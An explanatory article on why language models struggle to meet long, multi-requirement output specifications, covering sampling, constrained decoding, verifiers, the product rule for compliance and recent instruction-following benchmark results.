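# Controlling Generative Models to Follow Long, Detailed Output Specifications

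## Output specifications and how a language model produces text

An output specification is the full set of requirements that a piece of machine-generated text or code must meet. A person asking a large language model for a product description may want it under a hundred words, in British spelling, with no mention of the price. A program that calls the same model may need the answer in a fixed format so that other software can read it. *PROMPTEVALS* (2025), a dataset of checks for production systems that run on language models, covers the usual range: structured formats, length, terms to leave out, particular dialects of code, and style, tone or persona. Each such condition is one requirement, also called a constraint or an instruction in research papers.

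What makes a specification harder than a list of wishes is the word "and". Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, a benchmark of conversations that carry several requirements each, write this as a product. Every requirement has a test that returns 1 if the output meets it and 0 if not, and the output's result is all of these numbers multiplied together:

pass = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ

A single zero makes the whole product zero, so a near miss scores zero. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) also records partial scores. A 48-word text gets about 0.96 against a target of 50, but it still fails the strict test.

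Suppose a manufacturer has to recall a portable heater, and its software sends a laboratory test report to a language model with instructions to draft the recall notice. The specification has seven requirements:

1. The output is JSON, a plain-text format for labelled data, with exactly four fields: `product`, `batch`, `hazard` and `summary`.
2. The hazard comes from a fixed list: fire, electric shock, laceration, choking or poisoning.
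3. The summary has 120 to 150 words.
4. The summary contains two exact phrases, "Stop using this heater" and "Contact the retailer".
5. The summary contains no digits.
6. The tone is calm.
7. The supplied test report supports every claim in the notice.

These seven requirements are ordinary, and a careful clerk could meet them all in one sitting. A language model produces text differently, which largely explains why some requirements are easier to meet than others.

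### One token at a time

A language model produces the recall notice from left to right in tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens line up fairly well with words, but words in other languages break into smaller pieces. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. The notice's length limit is in words, but the model produces tokens, and no step of the procedure explicitly counts either.

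At each step the network takes in all the text so far, including the prompt, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

p(v | text so far) = exp(score of v) ÷ sum of exp(score of w) over every token w

Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then appends it to the text and runs the network again. It stops when it draws a special end token or the text reaches a length cap.

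Developers can make the draw less random by lowering the temperature, a setting that divides every score before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. The same model and prompt then produce the same text on every run, which is convenient for testing but doesn't ensure that the text follows the specification. If the most probable next token in the summary is a digit, greedy decoding will put the digit there every time.

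The probability of a whole output follows by multiplication. Write x for the prompt and y₁ to yₙ for the output's tokens. Then:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) × p(end | x, y₁ … yₙ)

*Express Your Doubts* (2025) writes the probability of an output as a product of next-token probabilities conditional on a prompt, and *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) includes the final factor, the probability of stopping after the last token. A requirement such as "no digits in the summary" defines a set of acceptable outputs, and the probability of meeting it is the sum of this product over every output in the set. The sampling loop handles one factor at a time and never computes that sum.

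Small risks per token therefore add up over a text. Suppose a summary must contain no digits, and the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of emitting one at each token. A 200-token summary then stays free of digits with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one summary in five breaks the rule.

### What a prompt can do and what a mask can do

The prompt enters the formula only as x, the text to the left of the output. It affects the output because some continuations are more probable after some texts than after others. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a likely token, and after "Charles", so is "Darwin". Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from an early model in which the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" produced "The small dog crossed the road", a plausible continuation of the English words but not a translation. Developers fix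 this with instruction tuning, which trains the model further on pairs of instructions and good responses so that the compliant response becomes the likely continuation.

A prompt can make compliance likely but cannot guarantee it. The exponential of any finite score is greater than zero, so softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, whatever the prompt contains. In the toy example, if an added instruction not to use the word "all" lowered its score by five points, a large shift, its probability would drop from 44% to about 0.5%. A mask replaces the score with minus infinity before the softmax, so the probability of "all" becomes exactly zero and the other three words have probabilities of 59%, 26% and 15%.

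In constrained decoding, software applies this kind of mask at every step. It uses a grammar, a set of formal rules that defines exactly which strings are valid, to work out which tokens could still lead to a valid output. Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that any output that reaches its end token under such a mask is valid under the grammar. This is because each permitted token leaves a text that can still be completed validly, and the end token is permitted only once the text is complete.

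OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes a model trained to follow complicated schemas, which are formal descriptions of the fields, types and allowed values of structured data. Training alone brought the model to 93% on OpenAI's own benchmark, and adding a mask raised the score to 100%. The model is long out of date, but the reason for the gap does not depend on the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decode-Time Grammars* that prompting and fine-tuning can make a wrong continuation rare, but the sampler can still choose it. In their example, a model writing in a specialised programming language kept producing `T.Buffer`, a spelling from a neighbouring language, instead of the correct `T.Tensor`. A prompt has to outweigh that tendency, while a mask removes the wrong spelling with the same amount of computation however strong the tendency is.

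Some common sampling settings also set probabilities to zero, but without regard to the specification. Truncation sampling, which *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) analyses, discards at each step every token whose probability falls below a threshold, to avoid odd word choices. The threshold removes digits where the model was unlikely to write one anyway but keeps them where a digit is probable, which is where the recall notice needs protection.

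### Which requirements a grammar, a program or a reader can settle

Masks could enforce the whole specification if a grammar could express every requirement. For the recall notice, a grammar can easily express three: the JSON with its four fields, the fixed list of hazards, and the ban on digits in the summary. A schema covers the first two directly. OpenAI's examples include a database query whose column names and comparison operators each come from a closed list, and a list of hazards works the same way. For the ban on digits, the rule for the summary's text leaves out the characters 0 to 9, while the rule for the batch field keeps them.

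The guarantee covers only the form of the output. OpenAI warns that values inside a valid JSON object can still be wrong. For example, a mask that admits only the five listed hazards still allows "choking" for a heater that catches fire. The guarantee also applies only to finished outputs. A notice cut off by the length cap is not valid JSON, and a model may refuse the request altogether.

The word limit and the two exact phrases are best checked by a verifier, a program that decides whether an output meets a requirement. *RECAST* (2025), a dataset for training models on many requirements at once, describes rule-based constraints as objective conditions that something like a Python function can test, and lists length, format and language among them. A grammar could in principle express the word limit and the phrases too, because the count stops at 150. But it would have to distinguish every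 running total from 0 to 150 and, for each total, which of the phrases, if any, had already appeared, which makes 604 combinations before allowing for half-finished phrases. A verifier needs a line or two of code for each requirement and runs after the text is complete.

A fixed grammar cannot express some other conditions, even in principle. Suppose the manufacturer also required the summary to repeat whatever name appears in the product field. If names can be any length, no context-free grammar, the type that constrained decoding commonly uses, can express this rule. Zhang and colleagues prove the equivalent for code, where a program must declare every name before referring to it. They therefore rebuild the grammar during generation as new names appear. A verifier can check the product-name rule by comparing two strings.

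Judging whether the tone is calm and whether the test report supports each claim takes more than a simple program. No program can reliably decide whether a paragraph about a burning heater is calm, and checking for support means comparing each claim with the laboratory's findings. If the report records melted insulation in 3 of 20 units, it supports "three of twenty heaters" but not "most heaters". It also supports "some heaters", but that tells the reader less. A person can make these decisions, and so can a model judge, which is a second language model instructed to grade the first one's output.

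The line between verifiers and judgement is less sharp than the one between grammars and everything else. Part of *COMPLEXIF* uses rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria in plain language, such as whether a response keeps the persona of a tour guide. A program can test 2,044 of the 10,003 rubric items, and model judges handle the other 7,959. A program can often check part of a requirement that otherwise needs judgement, too. If a summary must be calm, for example, a verifier could reject any that contains an exclamation mark or a word from a list of alarming terms. It would catch only some of the summaries that aren't calm, so it can support a judgement about tone but cannot replace one.

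A program can check generated text for any requirement that a grammar can express, and for some that a grammar cannot. It therefore makes sense to sort requirements by the strongest method that fits each one.

| Class | Recall-notice requirements |
|---|---|
| A grammar can express it | JSON with four named fields; hazard from the fixed list; no digits in the summary |
| A program can check it on the finished output | 120 to 150 words; two exact phrases |
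| It needs judgement | calm tone; every claim supported by the test report |

### Two ways to count success

Now suppose the manufacturer's software generates three notices, A, B and C, and someone checks each of them against the seven requirements.

| Output | What is wrong | Requirements met | Meets all seven? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | 7 of 7 | yes |
| B | the summary has 163 words | 6 of 7 | no |
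| C | the summary contains "3 of 20", and mentions injuries that the test report does not | 5 of 7 | no |

The per-requirement rate is the share of individual requirements met, averaged over outputs. For the three notices, it is 18 out of 21, or 86%. The all-requirements rate is the share of outputs that meet every requirement in their specification. For the same notices, it is one in three, or 33%.

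The per-requirement and all-requirements rates can differ widely, and neither determines the other. If the same three failures had all fallen in one notice, the all-requirements rate would have been 67%. If each notice had contained one failure, it would have been zero. The per-requirement rate would have stayed at 86% in both cases. Across the fifteen models that Vasileva tested, outputs with eight requirements met 40.7% of them on average, and only 5.7% of outputs met all eight. On the rubric tasks in *COMPLEXIF*, the fourteen models met 90.6% of individual items, but the share of tasks that each model fully passed ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%.

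The all-requirements rate matters most to the manufacturer, since it cannot publish notice B or notice C as they stand. The per-requirement rate is more useful for diagnosis, particularly when someone breaks it down by requirement and finds, for example, that the word limit causes most of the failures. Published figures may not be directly comparable if specifications differ in size, because an average can either weight every output equally or pool all the requirements, as Xu and colleagues do. Pooling gives a task with twenty items twenty times the weight of a task with one.

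### Where control can act

*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) sorts methods for steering a model's output into training, prompting and decoding. Training changes the network's weights, which shifts the token probabilities for every later request. Prompting places the specification, often with examples, before the output, which shifts the probabilities for that request only. Decoding methods act after the network scores the possible next tokens and before one is sampled, which is the only point where a mask can rule a token out. A fourth method, checking, applies verifiers, model judges or human readers to the finished output. Output that fails is repaired, rejected or resampled, which means generating again from the same prompt.

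## How compliance falls as requirements accumulate

Suppose a model meets each of the recall notice's seven requirements 95% of the time. If failures on different requirements are independent, the chance that a notice meets all seven is 0.95⁷, or about 70%.

### The product rule

An output passes only if every one of its tests returns 1. The probability of that is always a chain of factors:

p(all) = p(v₁ = 1) × p(v₂ = 1 | v₁ = 1) × … × p(vₙ = 1 | v₁ = … = vₙ₋₁ = 1)

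Each factor is the chance of meeting one more requirement, given that the output meets the earlier ones. If failures are independent, each factor is that requirement's own success rate. When all n rates equal p, the product is pⁿ.

| Success rate on each requirement | 5 requirements | 10 requirements | 20 requirements | 100 requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | under 0.01% |
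| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

The rule also gives the success rate a model needs on each requirement to reach an overall target. To meet 100 requirements together 95% of the time, a model needs a rate of 0.95^(1/100) on each, which is about 99.95%, or one failure in roughly 1,950 attempts. When failure rates are small, their sum is close to the overall failure rate, so dividing the allowed 5% by 100 gives nearly the same answer, a 0.05% failure rate for each requirement.

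Some limits hold whether or not failures are independent. The share of outputs that meet every requirement cannot exceed the share that meet the hardest one. The share that fail at least one requirement cannot exceed the sum of the individual failure rates, so if ten requirements each fail 1% of the time, at most 10% of outputs fail. Only 1% fail if all ten requirements always fail together, while independent failures give 9.6%, close to the worst case. These limits are much looser when individual compliance rates are low. If eight requirements are each met 50% of the time, the share of outputs that meet all eight could be anywhere from zero to 50%, and would be 0.4% if failures were independent.

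Guaranteeing a requirement removes its factor from the product. Three of the recall notice's seven requirements can be expressed in a grammar. If a mask enforces those three and each of the other four is met 95% of the time, the share of finished notices that meet every requirement rises from 70% to 81%.

### A requirement can get harder in company

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) shows that multiplying the success rates for requirements tested alone poorly predicts how often a model will meet them all together. The paper introduces two benchmarks that keep the task fixed while the number of requirements grows, so that differences in task difficulty aren't mistaken for an effect of the count. ManyIFEval adds one to ten requirements on keywords, length, formatting, letter case and punctuation to each of 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip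 to Japan. StyleMBPP adds one to six style rules, such as a maximum line length, a licence notice and explanatory comments in every function, to each of 500 short Python problems. Both benchmarks exclude conflicting combinations and use programs to check every requirement.

The product rule estimates how often a model meets all its requirements by multiplying the rates at which it meets each one. In tests of six models, all now old, the estimate was off by an average of 34 percentage points for ten text requirements and 31 points for six code rules when the rates came from giving each requirement alone. The error fell to 2 points and 1 point when the rates came from giving the requirements together. The large errors therefore arose because the individual rates changed when the requirements were combined, not because the rule itself was unsound.

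Line length shows how large that shift can be. When it was the only rule, Gemini 1.5 Pro met it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97%. With the five other style rules present, their rates were 20% and 2%, so at most 2% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's programs can have met all six rules. Harada and colleagues do not identify the cause. One possibility is that the licence notice and the comments add long lines of prose that a bare function would not contain. The share of programs that passed their functional tests stayed fairly level throughout, so the models were still solving the programming problem while breaking the style rules.

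Harada and colleagues fitted a simple curve that predicts how often a model meets every requirement from the number of requirements alone. Its prediction for ten requirements was off by 15 points when they fitted it on prompts with up to five, and by 3 when they fitted it on prompts with up to nine. For someone with a long specification, this means testing with close to the full number of requirements.

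### Up to twelve requirements at once

Vasileva extended the number of requirements to twelve and tested newer models in a benchmark called Constraint Saturation Evaluation. Each of its 4,527 prompts asks for a short text and attaches requirements from a pool of 36 types. One example asks for an essay on renewable energy without the letter "e", in exactly three paragraphs, with no word longer than eight characters, and with the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Programs check all 36 types, and they ran 369,753 checks on the answers from fifteen models.

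A simple formula describes the average per-requirement rate when a prompt has k requirements:

per-requirement rate ≈ 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Each added requirement therefore reduces the average rate to about 92% of its previous value, from 72% with one requirement to 41% with eight and 29% with twelve. Vasileva fitted the formula to the results for one to eight requirements, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve to within 0.2 percentage points on average. The rate at which outputs meet every requirement falls much faster, from 70.7% with one requirement to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve.

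These averages cover very different models, some of which are shown in the table. The first three columns of figures give the share of individual requirements met. The next gives the share of outputs that met every requirement, across all requirement counts. The last gives the smallest number of requirements at which fewer than half of outputs met them all.

| Model | 1 requirement | 8 requirements | 12 requirements | All met, all counts | Below half at |
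|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 64.2% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 49.6% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 39.4% | 4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 80.3% | 50.2% | 23.5% | 31.6% | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.1% | 53.8% | 42.4% | 24.1% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 22.4% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 12.4% | 2 |
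| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4% | 14.7% | 11.8% | 7.2% | 1 |

Twelve of the fifteen models' success rates fell below half at three requirements or fewer. Success on a single requirement poorly predicted success on more. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than Claude 4.7 Opus with one requirement, but its success rate was less than half of Claude's with eight.

Some of that difference comes from the test's set-up. The prompt told models to put the answer between two tags, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 47% of its responses, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73%. Without the tags, the verifiers scored the whole response, including any working, and it often failed. Claude 4.7 Opus also had four times the output limit of the other models, which raised its rank considerably. The verifiers also made mistakes. In a check of near misses on a list-ordering requirement, about 27% of the supposed failures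 were correct lists that the program could not read. The evidence for the overall decline is therefore stronger than the evidence for any model's exact score. Newer models will probably start from higher rates, but those rates will multiply in the same way as requirements are added.

Conflicts between requirements do not explain the decline, because Vasileva's software rejected combinations that no text could satisfy. It rejected about 32% of random sets of four requirements and 98% of random sets of twelve. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, gave models up to twenty instructions at once from a pool of 24 checked by program, and the share that models followed fell from about 96% to as low as 20%. They attribute the fall to conflicts between particular pairs. For example, a demand for JSON output was impossible to combine with nine of the other instructions. Part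 of their decline, unlike Vasileva's, therefore comes from specifications that were impossible to meet.

### Why the average must not go into the formula

At eight requirements, the average compliance rate per requirement is 40.7%, and the measured rate of meeting all eight is 5.7%. That is some 75 times higher than the product rule predicts from the average (0.407⁸, or about 0.08%). Yet Vasileva describes failures on different requirements as nearly independent.

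Most of the problem is that 40.7% is an average across models. Suppose one model meets each requirement 80% of the time and another 10%. With eight requirements, the stronger model meets all of them in about 17% of outputs and the weaker one in almost none, so the average is about 8%. Averaging their individual rates first gives 45%, and 0.45⁸ is only 0.17%. This calculation misses that raising each model's rate to the eighth power widens the relative gap between them, so the stronger model produces nearly all the passing outputs.

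The same thing happens with the real figures. At eight requirements, the product rule gives about 17% for GPT-5.5 and almost zero for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Applying it to each of the fifteen models separately and then averaging gives about 1.5%, which is twenty times the naive answer but still well below 5.7%.

Failures that occur together can explain some of the rest. An essay with the wrong number of sentences fails every requirement that depends on the sentence count, and a response without answer tags may fail nearly everything. Vasileva measured the correlation between failures on pairs of requirements, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always fail together. The average was only 0.067, but eight requirements form 28 pairs, so even weak connections can add up. Specifications also vary in difficulty, and a response meets every requirement in an easy set far more often than the average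 pass rate suggests.

When requirements within one specification have unequal success rates, the error goes the other way. If one requirement always succeeds and another succeeds half the time, their average is 75%, and squaring it gives 56%, but the true rate of meeting both is 50%. The safe procedure is to measure each requirement's rate on a single model and a fixed specification, with all the other requirements present, and multiply those rates. The result is still an estimate, and it can be wrong if requirements fail for shared reasons.

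Vasileva's comparison of actual success with the rate predicted under independence shows how easily such comparisons can mislead. Even with a single requirement, actual success exceeded the prediction by 26 points, a gap that dependence between requirements cannot explain. The prediction apparently used success rates averaged over all requirement counts, which are far lower than the rate for a requirement on its own.

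### Requirements that depend on the whole text

As requirements accumulate, compliance falls faster for some kinds than for others. In Vasileva's results, each added requirement reduced compliance with structural requirements, such as exact counts of words, sentences or paragraphs, by 7.3% of the single-requirement rate. For lexical requirements, which concern particular words or letters, the reduction was 3.6%. Across all models and numbers of requirements, texts avoided a forbidden word 90% of the time, included a list of mandatory words 80% of the time, had the right number of sentences 54% of the time, and had the right number of paragraphs 40% of the time.

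Across the 36 requirement types, compliance tended to fall faster for those with a wider gap between partial and full success, which may help explain the decline. When a prompt required every word to be different, outputs scored 78.6% on a scale that gives partial credit, but only 28.4% fully complied. For mandatory words, the gap was about two points, since outputs mostly either had the words or did not. Vasileva interprets the gap as the difference between understanding a requirement and keeping to it throughout the response.

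The evidence for that reading is suggestive at best. A requirement's basic difficulty predicts its decline almost as well as the gap does. Avoiding a letter should be a clear case of a rule that a model must follow throughout a response, and its gap is 49 points. Yet with eight or more requirements, models still followed it 95% as often as when it was the only requirement. When models attempted the rule and broke it in the essay itself, 71% of the violations came in the first fifth of the response, which does not look like gradual loss of control.

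The labels are also imperfect. Vasileva classifies as lexical both an acrostic, in which the sentences' first letters spell a word, and a rule that every sentence must start with a given letter. Compliance with both fell about as fast as compliance with the exact sentence count. They resemble the sentence count more than a forbidden word because they also depend on where every sentence begins. It might be better to distinguish requirements that can be met in one place from those that depend on the whole text. By that distinction, the word limit in the recall notice would be more likely to be broken than the requirement to include the two exact phrases.

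### Failures that cluster in the same tasks

The program-checked part of *COMPLEXIF* has 1,245 tasks. Each task has four to ten user turns, with one to three requirements stated along the way, and the final response must meet them all. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model had solved it at least once in eight attempts, so impossible combinations cannot explain the failures. Many requirements call for exact control of wording. In one task, the last word of each sentence had to be the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 made two of the three links correctly, then ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light".

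The best of the fourteen models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of these tasks, and the average was 25.1%. The average pass rate was 33.4% with one requirement, 20.5% with two, and 12.5% with three. The per-requirement rate did not fall and stayed between 33% and 40%. The drop here came from having to meet several requirements at once, with no sign that each became harder when combined with others. But one to three requirements is a short range. Vasileva's formula predicts that the per-requirement rate would lose only about 15% of its starting value over that range, and a slightly easier mix of requirements could hide that loss.

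All fourteen models did better than the product rule predicts, by 3 points on average at two requirements and by 6 at three. Xu and colleagues attribute this to differences between tasks, some of which make every requirement hard to meet. Of the 1,168 tasks they examined individually, 36% were failed by all fourteen models and 4% by none. When failures are concentrated in the same tasks, fewer tasks fail overall than the product rule predicts.

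On *COMPLEXIF*, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept about half of its single-requirement pass rate at three requirements, while the Claude and open-weight models kept about a third. In Vasileva's test, however, it was among the models that declined fastest. The *COMPLEXIF* result makes it more likely that the missing answer tags, rather than an unusual weakness with combined requirements, caused much of that decline.

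The other part of *COMPLEXIF* uses rubrics, with items such as tone, persona and scope. Models met 90.6% of these items, compared with 37.5% of program-checked requirements, but the rubric tasks have more items, 6.8 on average. On average, models passed 75.7% of tasks with at most three items but only 28.3% of those with 15 to 20. Here too, failures tend to occur in the same tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro met 89% of items in the longest tasks, so it would have passed about 15% of those tasks if failures were independent. It passed 36%, although there were only 24 tasks of that length.

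Part of the contrast between the two halves may come from the graders. Model judges decided most of the rubric items, and the choice of judge changed a model's pass rate by up to 8.7 points. Harada and colleagues found a larger distortion with an older judge, GPT-4o. It graded 81.5% of outputs with five requirements as meeting all five, while program checks found that 57.4% did. But a lenient judge could hardly account for the whole difference between 37.5% and 90.6%. Xu and colleagues point out that users routinely make requests like the rubric items, whereas the program-checked requirements demand unusual precision about form.

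### Keywords by the thousand

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) calls the decline in compliance as requirements accumulate a "multiply-replicated phenomenon". Yet one line of tests seems to show models coping with hundreds or thousands of instructions at a time. It began with IFScale, a benchmark that Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues introduced in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025). The model must write a business report that includes a list of exact words, which grows from 10 words to 500. Each word counts as one instruction, and a program searches the report for it.

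Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the twenty models at 500 required words, including 68.9% of them. The strongest models stayed nearly perfect up to about 150 words or more and then declined, some others declined steadily, and the weakest dropped early and levelled out at between 7% and 15%. GPT-4o fell from 94% at 10 words to 49% at 100 and 15% at 500. At high counts, most errors were omissions rather than near misses such as "accountable" for "accountability".

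In May 2026 Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring and testing AI systems, repeated the experiment. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) reports that three of the original models still produced much the same curves, while the new models included every word when given 500. Arize had to build a list of 10,000 words to find their limits. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words up to a count of 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to 5,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at around 750. The runs were small, with 92 calls to GPT-5.5, and Arize has a commercial interest in the subject, but the gain over the 2025 models is too large to be sampling noise.

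These scores are per-requirement rates. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 words leaves out about 50 of them, so it fails the strict test. In the original study, o3's 97.8% at 250 words means five or six missing words per report. Neither study contradicts the product rule, because neither measures how often a report contains every word on the list.

The individual rates are high because the model can include a keyword at any convenient point in a long report, and nothing it writes later can undo that. An exact word count depends on the whole text, since every word changes the total and the report has to stop at exactly the right one. Keywords also rarely interfere with each other, except by making the report longer, whereas changing a sentence to fix its length can upset the word count, the paragraph structure and any rule about how sentences begin.

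Both tests included GPT-5.5, so their results can be compared fairly directly. The model included 99% of 5,000 keywords, but it met only 80% of Vasileva's requirements when given eight, and with seven it already failed at least one in more than half of its outputs. Arize concludes that developers can now give models instruction files with thousands of rules, though it acknowledges that its test measures only whether named items are included. That conclusion is reasonable for a file of required terms, but the number of rules is a poor guide when the file also sets lengths, structure and ordering, because even seven such rules may be too many.

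## Long outputs, nested requirements and long conversations

Long outputs, nested requirements and long conversations can make even a specification with few requirements hard to meet, and they cause different failures. Suppose the heater manufacturer wants a safety manual with a chapter for each of its hundred products. Some rules are nested, meaning they apply only inside one part of the manual, such as a rule that the second table of each chapter lists spare parts. If an editor works on the manual with the model in a chat, a rule from the first message may also have to hold fifty replies later.

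### Outputs that stop early or skip ahead

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, asked models for documents of 5 to 500 sections, including novels, diaries, customer-service dialogues and Python libraries. They ran each prompt five times and measured length volatility as the standard deviation of the five lengths divided by their mean.

In tasks of up to 50 sections, models failed about half the time. Beyond 50, none completed the task as instructed. When the target was a story of 100 chapters and about 20,000 words, GPT-4o mini averaged 7 chapters and 959 words. LongWriter-8B, a model fine-tuned for long texts, averaged 45 chapters and 6,320 words, with a volatility of 45%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's volatility was only 2% because it wrote two chapters and about 176 words every time.

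Some outputs ended with a pleasantry such as "I hope these sections are helpful". One skipped from chapter 10 to chapter 40 and then included a statement that the work was finished, and another repeated near-synonyms in a loop. Random sampling was not the main cause, since even with greedy decoding Qwen2.5-7B stopped after about 14 of 50 sections.

He and colleagues also attached rules to randomly chosen sections, which had to begin with a given letter, contain a keyword or keep to a theme. Most models followed these rules in documents of up to 50 sections. The number of correct sections stopped rising once documents reached around 100 sections, and for two models it was lower at 500 sections than at 200. In the 500-section task, 100 sections had a rule, and no model got more than 40 of them right. The failures include both sections that broke their rule and sections that the model never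 wrote, so the result does not show how much of the problem was forgetting.

These models date mostly from 2024 and 2025, and the thresholds have probably changed since then. In Arize's keyword test, GPT-5.5 included nearly all of 5,000 required words in one report, so it can at least keep writing for thousands of words.

He and colleagues propose a remedy called GLoBo, which changes token scores during generation. GLoBo tracks the length of the current section. Once the section reaches its target length, GLoBo waits for a full stop or line break, then adds a large bonus to the scores of the tokens in the next section's title. If neither appears within a set number of tokens, such as 100, it adds the bonus anyway. It also gives the end token zero probability until the last section and blocks stock closing phrases.

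On the 100-chapter story, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 88 chapters and 15,651 words with GLoBo, compared with 10 chapters and 445 words without it. A model judge gave both versions the same quality score, and GLoBo slowed generation by about 11%. Volatility fell only from 17% to 14%. The paper's abstract reports a 148% gain in length and a 69% cut in volatility over the base model, but those figures match the comparison with LongWriter-8B. The benefit for other models is harder to assess because the paper gives two different baseline length accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B at 100 sections, 1.7% and 48.3%.

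GLoBo enforces only the skeleton of the document. Nothing in it makes a chapter include its keyword or keep to its theme.

### Requirements that apply to one region

When an output has more parts, it is also less clear which part a requirement applies to. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) added an unrelated question to writing prompts that each had one formatting rule. Adding one arithmetic problem reduced compliance with a required closing phrase by 17 points in two models and by 50 in a third, but the models mostly still obeyed bans on commas or particular words. Mittal attributes the difference to memory, because a model can apply a ban at every token but has to remember a closing phrase until the end.

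The test had only six prompts per rule, and it may partly measure confusion about which part of the response a rule applies to. For example, if a prompt asks for an essay that ends with a set phrase and then for the answer to a sum, a model might end the essay with the phrase and then answer the sum. The checker would record a failure because it tests the end of the whole response.

*IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) represents the specification as a tree to make the scope of every requirement explicit. The root is the whole response, and each node below it is a region inside its parent, such as a JSON field, a list item or the section under a heading. In one example, the response must be a news brief written as a JSON object with a headline and a list of three bullets. The headline must include "report" and "policy" and have at most 60 characters, and each bullet may have at most 15 words.

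The checker follows the same tree. It parses the response as JSON, extracts the headline, and only then looks for the two words and counts the characters. A checker that ignored scope would accept the word "policy" anywhere in the response. If the checker cannot find a region, it marks every requirement on that region and on everything inside it as failed.

The benchmark has 600 prompts, 150 at each depth from 0 to 3. At depth 0 every requirement applies to the whole response, and at depth 3 there are regions nested three levels deep. Nesting is common in practice. Mao and Chen found 606 prompt templates specifying an output format in open-source projects, and 68% had at least one nested region, though only 25 reached depth 3 or more.

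The table gives the share of outputs that met every requirement.

| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7% | 49.3% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63.3% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.0% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.0% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
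| Qwen3.6 35B | 48.7% | 7.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

Prompts at depth 3 also appear to have roughly seven times as many requirements as flat ones. This estimate comes from comparing each model's overall per-requirement rate, which pools all the requirements, with its rates at each depth. With that many more requirements, the product rule alone would lower the all-requirements rate. GPT-5.5's per-requirement rate did not fall between depths 1 and 3 (59.8%, 59.7% and 66.9%), so the decline in its all-requirements rate over that range looks like an effect of the number of requirements.

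The drop from depth 0 to depth 1 is different because GPT-5.5's per-requirement rate also fell, from 95.2% to 59.8%. Much of this drop probably comes from regions the checker could not find. On the five requirement types that were hardest across all models, including exact word counts, GPT-5.5 passed 82% to 98% of the time. Those rates are hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 65% unless a single structural fault often caused many requirements to fail at once.

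Some of these faults may be trivial. In the published example, the checker parses the entire response as JSON, so if an introductory sentence came before a correct object, the object and everything inside it would fail. A mask that guaranteed the outer structure would prevent this.

### The same rule fifty replies later

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) built 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. A simulated user asks a new everyday question each turn, and the constraints come from real chats. A model judge checks every reply against all the constraints in force at that point. Ten of the eleven models tested are open-weight.

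When models had one constraint from the first turn, their average success rate fell by 26% by turn 50. It fell by 38% with three constraints from the start, and by 63% when the second and third were added later. The 63% drop compares one constraint at the start with three at the end, so it combines the effects of a longer conversation and more constraints. The success rate of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the models, fell by up to 12% with a single constraint and 40% when constraints accumulated.

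Some of the decline may have occurred because the software dropped the oldest turns, possibly including the constraint itself, when a conversation outgrew a model's context window. But neither lost text nor a growing list of rules can explain the decline in another set of conversations. There, a new constraint replaced the old one every five or ten turns, so only one was ever in force and it was always recent. Success returned to its initial level at each replacement and then fell again, often faster than at the start.

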